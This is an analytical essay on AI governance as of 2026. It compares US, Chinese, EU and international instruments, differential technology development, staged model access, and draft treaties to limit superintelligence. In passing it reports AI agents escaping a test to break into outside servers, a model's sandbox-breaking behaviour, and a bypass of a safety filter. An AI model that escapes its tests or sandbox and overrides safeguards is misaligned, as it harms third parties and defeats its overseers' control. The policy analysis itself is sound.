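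China already checks many AI products before launch, which is roughly what Amodei wants the United States to do. The Chinese rules focus on the content a model produces for the public, while Amodei's tests would focus on whether it could help someone cause destruction. The Chinese rules also exempt research and development that a company has not opened to the public, so they do not slow training.

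### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, have agreed to talk about it. They held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

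China and the US tried again in September 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits that was to meet in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean that the two sides negotiated about machines that far surpass people.

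Some commentators compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, the published terms leave unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, how quickly, and whether it would have to name the company.

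The new dialogue could also end as suddenly as the old one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier AI talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, as it had the climate talks. American officials saw them more as a specialised channel for managing risk. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 because the Speaker of the House had visited Taiwan. If it sees the new AI dialogue the same way, it may well cancel it when relations worsen.

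Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No known official readout from either government confirms the phrase. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

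Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second rule is much narrower than the first. A drone that picked a single target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The second is also easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal, nine months earlier, to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

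Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), doubts that the two countries can take strong joint action. She says both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have "professed the value of AI for global competition".

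Trump was blunter about his reluctance in September, days after agreeing to the channel, when he asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" He meant that he saw no need to act because the United States was ahead. A leader who thinks this way sees a prisoner's dilemma, so better communication with Beijing would not be enough to change his choice.

### Everyone else

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

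The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Tanner and colleagues summarise a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The two governments that did not sign therefore have authority over most of the relevant machines. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but this only partly makes up for the governments' absence because both companies can leave whenever they like.

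The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and, under President Biden, the United States signed it, but China did not.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them, but each state may choose how to deal with other companies. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it where they are protecting national security. It also mostly leaves out research and development, so a frontier developer could train a model for years without being affected by it. States report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, which can discuss failures but cannot fine anyone.

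The United Nations has the widest membership, but its text is the least specific so far. All 193 member states could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The scientific panel presented its report there but made no policy recommendations, because its chairs feared these would politicise the evidence. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

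Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used a speech in Barbados on 23 November to call for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. The timetable is tight because the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to secure the agreement.

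The United States and China are recruiting other countries to separate AI projects, neither of which is mainly about restraining development. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

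### The answers side by side

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Run internal controls and monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | Outside auditors and the companies' own boards | No set penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal agencies; developers may opt in | Developers who opt in give up to 30 days' access before release | Treasury and two security agencies | No penalty for developers |
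| California's SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | State officials, relying on disclosures and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Amodei's proposal (June 2026, not law) | Developers above a compute threshold | Pass outside tests for four dangers | A public agency or authorised private testers | Government can block release |
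| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Makers that supply the EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | Fines; removal from the EU market |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses (postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Makers and users of these systems | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | Mostly national authorities | Fines; removal from the EU market |
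| China's generative AI measures (in force) | Companies serving the Chinese public | Control content; assess and register influential services | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Warnings, corrections, suspension |
| US–China channel and dialogue (September 2026) | Two governments | Discuss risks and undefined "incidents" | Nobody | No set penalty |
| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026, by US accounts) | Two governments | Keep humans in major military decisions; adopt undefined "guardrails" | Nobody | No set penalty |
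| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Allow outside testing "where appropriate"; share alerts | No common inspector | No known penalty |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Keep AI use consistent with human rights | Conference of the parties, using states' reports | Discussion and negotiation |
| Guterres's proposed framework (November 2026) | Nobody yet | Undecided | "Independent oversight", still undefined | Undecided |

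### Where the agreements meet and clash

Outside testing and incident reporting recur in these instruments, from California to Paris. Developers mind these measures least because they can accept both without slowing down. No instrument in the table limits the pace of development for everyone, and even the European Commission cannot stop a training run in California or Shanghai.

Governments and companies also agree less about incidents than they appear to. Suppose another developer's agents escape a test and break into someone's servers, as OpenAI's did in July. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a sign of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, so the same break-in might count there. Companies that signed the Paris Call have promised to share alerts about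 serious incidents, but Google and Meta have not. The US and Chinese governments would have a channel for talking to each other but no agreement on when to use it.

There is a similar gap for military use, which both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention leave out. The governments with the most detailed rules for AI in hiring have almost no enforceable rules for AI in war. The few understandings that address military use are between the United States and China, and consist of statements by leaders or their ministers.

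On other matters the rules conflict. Trump's June order rejects compulsory approval before release, while China requires assessments for many public services and Amodei wants something similar for frontier models. A developer that restricts a dangerous use to satisfy European regulators or its own safety framework could lose federal contracts under the June memorandum if it imposes the same limits on the US government. Selling the government a less restricted version would satisfy both sets of rules, but the most powerful customer would then face the fewest limits.

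### Do voluntary promises lead to laws?

Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters as "a start." According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation that makes models safer.

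Amodei gives the best reason to start with weak measures. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. If companies disclosed their methods first, legislators could use that information to write narrower, better rules. The obvious objection, made in the UN panel's report, is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

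Events since 2023 offer some support for the defenders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California then required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. It was harder to oppose the law as unworkable because the companies had already shown that they could do it.

The Seoul companies also said that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. This promise mattered most for pacing because keeping it would slow a company down, whereas publishing a document does not. But in February 2026 Anthropic, one of these companies, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

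Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023. These led to a binding order that October, which required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Congress never turned the order into law, so President Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Critics say the new accord will take the place of legislation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the harm to Americans. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.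 In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A signing ceremony lets politicians show those voters that they have acted.

Between countries, the case for small steps is stronger, because no legislature is ready to pass a tougher rule instead. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that starting with something relatively easy "can also build more mutual trust" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be "an important starting point". If both sides used a crisis line honestly a few times, each would have some evidence about whether the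 other keeps its word, which is useful in an assurance game.

Within the United States, the critics have the stronger argument for now. California's legislators could turn the Seoul promises into law because they didn't need the companies' or the president's consent. A federal version of the accord would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and the accord sets no date or event that would require anyone to draft that law. Republican losses in the November midterms may produce a Congress more willing to try.

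## Can a policy separate beneficial AI from harmful AI?

No law or agreement now slows AI development for everyone, and most governments want more AI of some kind. A policy could instead speed up technologies that protect people and delay those that endanger them, so that the protective ones arrive first. Advocates call this strategy, which predates frontier models, differential technological development.

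### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed the strategy because he expected bans to be broken. If a technology could be very profitable, somebody among the world's many independent powers will probably build it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited damage, but not for a weapon that copies itself, since a single violation could be fatal. But governments can influence how fast a technology develops, and perhaps which of two technologies comes first, so Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

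The strategy works only if policy can change the order in which technologies arrive. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) cites clean energy, where deliberate support brought low-emission technologies forward. It recommends advancing three kinds of technology: defensive technologies, which protect against a danger, as vaccines do; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. An earlier version, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. But someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change its timing relative to others, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable".

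Clean energy is also an easy case because an official can tell a solar panel from a coal plant and subsidise only the panel. People who accept the strategy for AI can still disagree about what to speed up. In 2002, Bostrom's own list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, which he thought could advise on policy and help contain other dangers. He knew that it was dangerous too, but expected that people would have to face those dangers sooner or later. Many people who worry about AI today would make superintelligence the first thing to delay.

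Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added the condition that technologies should protect people without giving a central authority more control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" of technologies such as air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions. He argues that a central authority may be wrong or dangerous itself, and gives the example of the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

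Buterin found one criticism of his original 2023 essay especially compelling. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all the defences he proposed, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. He answers with legal liability and, if that is too weak, an emergency measure to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. This would stop a cancer researcher's model along with everyone else's, so the measure would not separate beneficial AI from harmful AI, but it would allow time to develop a selective policy.

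### Five points at which a policy could choose

A government's first chance to favour beneficial AI over harmful AI comes when it chooses which research to fund. To choose well, officials must predict where a line of work will lead, years before anyone has results. Public funding can add protective work, but it cannot stop developers with private money from doing dangerous work. Private backers can support protective work too. 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed Buterin, reports that the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a start-up programme inspired by defensive acceleration.

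At the training stage, a regulator would have to predict what a model will be able to do. Nobody can do this well, so laws use the size of the training run as a proxy. Buterin argues that such proxies go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a leading model for what he puts at $6 million, and developers began to shift spending from training models to running them. An efficient developer can stay below a threshold, and a military project will probably be exempt.

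A regulator can test a finished model before release, which takes less foresight than judging it before it is built. But the testers still have to find the dangerous ability, and a few dozen of them may miss a trick that millions of users discover in a week. A developer can avoid a release rule by launching the model in another country or using it only inside the company. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies.

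An access policy lets some people use a capability before others, or instead of them. Under staged access, vetted users get it first. The provider must know who its customers are and whether they are telling the truth. Impostors, dishonest employees and people with stolen passwords can get past the check. Anyone content with a slightly weaker open-weight model can avoid the check altogether.

Rules about use need the least foresight because they can take effect after somebody does something harmful, but someone has to notice the harm. Buterin would make users liable for the damage they cause with AI, since they decide how to use it. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept holding companies liable if they build models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, to encourage them to secure it. A rule about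 use is hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home, and harder against an army. Liability can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that implant patenting fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

The later a policy acts, the less officials have to guess and the more people they have to watch.

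### Banning a use

Besides its postponed duties for high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. The clearest example of sorting by use is its newest ban, on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

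Apps made to undress people in photographs are unusually easy to separate from beneficial AI. They have almost no legitimate use, so a regulator can often judge them by their advertising, without inspecting customers' pictures or predicting what a model will learn.

The ban applies to a product, not to the underlying skill of image editing, which film studios and advertisers use every day. Someone determined to make such a picture may be able to do so with a general image model or a downloaded one, and an app's maker can operate from outside the EU. The ban can still prevent a lot of harm by making the apps harder to find, especially for teenagers who would not know how to run a model themselves. But it works because the app has one obvious purpose, unlike a frontier model, which has thousands.

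### One model, two products

Anthropic sorts customers instead. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on its cybersecurity and biology abilities. Organisations that want to use those abilities for cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

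In April 2026, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for its first Mythos model and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. According to TechSpot, when a request set off Fable 5's safeguards, the system silently passed it to an older model.

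A bypass soon turned up, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 63 per cent of the time. A provider therefore needs to notice people who keep trying, which requires keeping records of what customers send. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic among the terms.

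Filters also block innocent requests. Suppose one in every 10,000 biology requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocked would be innocent.

Anthropic has tried to block fewer legitimate requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the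 earlier blocks were mistakes. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check because they would need to know how many malicious requests get through, and attackers who succeed rarely disclose it.

Virology remains closed on Fable because a scientist designing a vaccine and one designing a weapon may ask many of the same questions, and a filter can do little to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore has to base access on who is asking, which makes a private company the judge of who deserves the best tools. A large bank can probably fill in the forms more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes efforts to widen access.

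### The same skill in attack and defence

Sometimes beneficial and harmful uses involve the same work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and cutting it from 128 bits to 64 would reduce an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴.

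HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no one and may have prevented a flawed standard. If banks had already relied on HAWK, a spy who found the same weakness and kept it secret would have been much closer to forging their signatures.

An inspector who read every line of the model's work could not have told whether it would help or harm people. The benefit depended on who asked for the result, whether anyone was using HAWK yet, and what the researcher did next. Staged access can influence who asks by giving people who are likely to report a flaw time to look for one before everyone else has the same ability.

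### How fast should each sector adopt?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) offers a way to think about how long to delay the riskier uses of AI. In its economic model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

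Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers μ, the estimated probability that one will ever happen. If λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where η is the probability that it could not switch back and L is everything it would lose by being stuck. Sectors that could do little damage should therefore switch first.

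In their main example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The technologies start equally good, and the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
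|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3% | 29% | 78% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 14% | 30% |

Every sector should have switched to the new technology after a little over 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement calls for a slower switch. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. The result holds only if the potential damage is large. If it is smaller than a sector's output from the new technology, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

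Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector has its own rate. A flat tax delays every sector but cannot change which goes first. If separate rates are impractical, a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others use it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, and argue that their results support the AI Act's approach of treating high-risk uses differently. Officials would still need a rough idea of how much harm the technology could do in each sector.

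Gans challenges the assumption that people learn about the danger by waiting, since some harms may appear only when people use the technology. Suppose that adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30 per cent chance it also does damage of 4 in each, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting at once loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4), but society learns whether the harm is real and can stop if it is. There is a 70 per cent chance that it isn't, in which case society gains another 1 in the second period, worth 0.63 on average after discounting. The total is an average gain of 0.43, so adopting is better than waiting. If nobody could undo the decision, adopting would lose 0.38 on average.

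The two models suit different harms. Anthropic could let biologists use Fable, learn how often its filter got in their way, and loosen it within weeks, but nobody should learn about engineered viruses by trial and error. A regulator can often judge whether a mistake can be undone more easily than whether a use is beneficial on balance, so it may be better to ask about reversibility first. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might be worthwhile as an experiment if it helped people learn, and staged access is such an experiment.

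### Is rough sorting good enough?

A policy can separate beneficial AI from harmful AI imperfectly and still be better than the alternatives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, warns that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat by the rival, in war, or in people losing control of the AI. An international limit on capability might reduce all three risks, but governments might not accept the monitoring it would require, and better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The paper therefore suggests that it "may be more feasible" to channel development towards forms of AI that favour defenders. This is a reason to try the approach, though the paper says more research is needed on whether and how it could be done, and there is not yet evidence here that it would work.

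Frontier models are general, which is one reason to doubt that a policy can separate beneficial AI from harmful AI. A model that learns to write good software also learns a lot about how software fails, and nobody knows how to train only the defensive half of that skill. This makes it very hard to sort models into beneficial and harmful ones at the funding or training stage. The problem is smaller after training, because a company that keeps its weights private can sell a general model and block some of what it can do. Fable's filters block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, but they only have to delay attackers long enough for defenders to get ahead.

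In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) doubts that withholding the best models helps defenders at all. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their own software before they release it. Skilled teams of attackers can already break into any organisation without AI, so they have less to gain from it. Attackers can also use open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and are unlikely to rely on closed models whose providers watch for abuse. If Saxe is right, a rule that withholds the best models mostly restrains people who would have used them well.

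Saxe wrote in July that AI had not caused a crisis in cybersecurity. Since September, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, as Saxe would have predicted. Others bought illicitly resold access to models, which suggests that providers' monitoring deters fewer attackers than he thought. The centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Saxe's main recommendation, to use AI to fix basic weaknesses such as out-of-date software and missing login checks.

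Staged access answers part of Saxe's objection, because it gives the best model to some defenders first. If open models are only months behind, those months are valuable, and Anthropic should admit more defenders quickly. Saxe also accepts some selection. He wants closed models to be widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", which selects by how people use a model instead of by who can access it. His argument is much stronger for software than for biology. A company can often repair a program within days of finding a flaw, while a new vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and distribute.

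Governments also disagree about what is beneficial, especially in military use. In his 2002 essay, Bostrom treated advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral, but counted them as good if they came from "countries we identify as responsible". Every government would include itself among those countries. American and Chinese agencies, for example, would each consider it beneficial to break the other's ciphers. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, yet he expects governments to exempt their own forces from any safety rule, as the AI Act does.

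A common policy could still cover matters on which governments agree. None wants private citizens to be able to make a pandemic virus, and none gains if a rival loses control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, which make nuclear weapons harder to use without authorisation. It argues that countries have a similar reason to share AI alignment methods. These methods would prevent accidents, but they would also make AI weapons more reliable, and each army could still use those weapons for whatever its government considered beneficial.

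## What would one binding international agreement contain?

Two groups of researchers have each worked out an agreement that the United States and China might sign because no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. One agreement would stop everyone from training more capable general models until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The other would let AI keep improving at an agreed speed and reach superintelligence in about 2040.

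### A limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete treaty text, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and think that AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. They therefore want these two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes almost every country.

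The two governments would be the first members of an executive council, which could adopt changes only by consensus. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, approve training runs and enforce research restrictions. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

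| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² calculations in about a week. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

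The ban would start well below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ operations) and California's law (10²⁶). DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the draft would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the limit. A hospital could keep its AI assistant and a car maker could train a better driving system, but nobody could train a more capable successor to Claude or GPT.

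Governments could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Each would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site open to inspectors. It would also have to update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. The US government might have to take chips from their owners and compensate them, which could be very expensive.

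The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because limits on compute become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

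Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to a state that refused to join. If that state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. All members would promise to help with reasonable measures, or at least not to obstruct them. This wording could permit sabotage and perhaps military force. Scher and colleagues accept that because they consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

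Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing does not recognise it as a state, so the draft suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

### A slower road to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what its authors want governments to do. They call this proposal "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that they think people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it forever.

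In the story, AI is about to take over AI research by the late 2020s. This could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly designs a better one. The American president proposes a deal to China, and the two countries begin to carry it out in 2029. It has five main steps:

1. Both governments declare their AI chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones and trace old ones through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the authors expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.
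2. The chips go into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
3. Developers publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including their methods. Data centres that serve customers can keep conversations private.
4. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on capability, at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts. They use large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence in about 2040, or later if the problem remains unsolved.

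In the scenario, this would feel nothing like a slowdown. Economic output grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, and by 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The government supports everyone else with a dividend.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would publish it and let governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use. One reader of the Plan A announcement objected that somebody might then publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which data-centre inspectors could not stop. A co-author replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A second commenter pointed out that secrecy has a similar weakness, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could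 run it without telling the other.

### One set of rules, two regulators

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, explains that each country would regulate its own companies while everyone could see what the others allowed. He is frustrated when people accuse the project of wanting a world regulator. Plan A is therefore a single policy in the sense that many governments would enforce one set of rules.

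It is less clear what happens when the regulators disagree. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model could learn dangerous skills after passing its safety tests. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

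The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. It argues that governments normally sign agreements to make bargaining more predictable, but this one would put each economy at the mercy of a rival and leave the rest to phone calls between leaders. One of the plan's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that bargaining with full information is still safer than racing in secret. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo comparing the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact.

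That alliance had a common enemy that both governments could see, whereas American and Chinese officials may disagree about whether a particular method is dangerous. The author's reply defends the plan's merits well, but it does not specify what a president would be signing. The draft agreement does better here because the existing limits stay in force if its council cannot agree.

### If Plan A breaks down

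Under Plan A the world would keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed, developers would resume the race with far more compute than before. The plan therefore gives each side a way to destroy the other's new chips.

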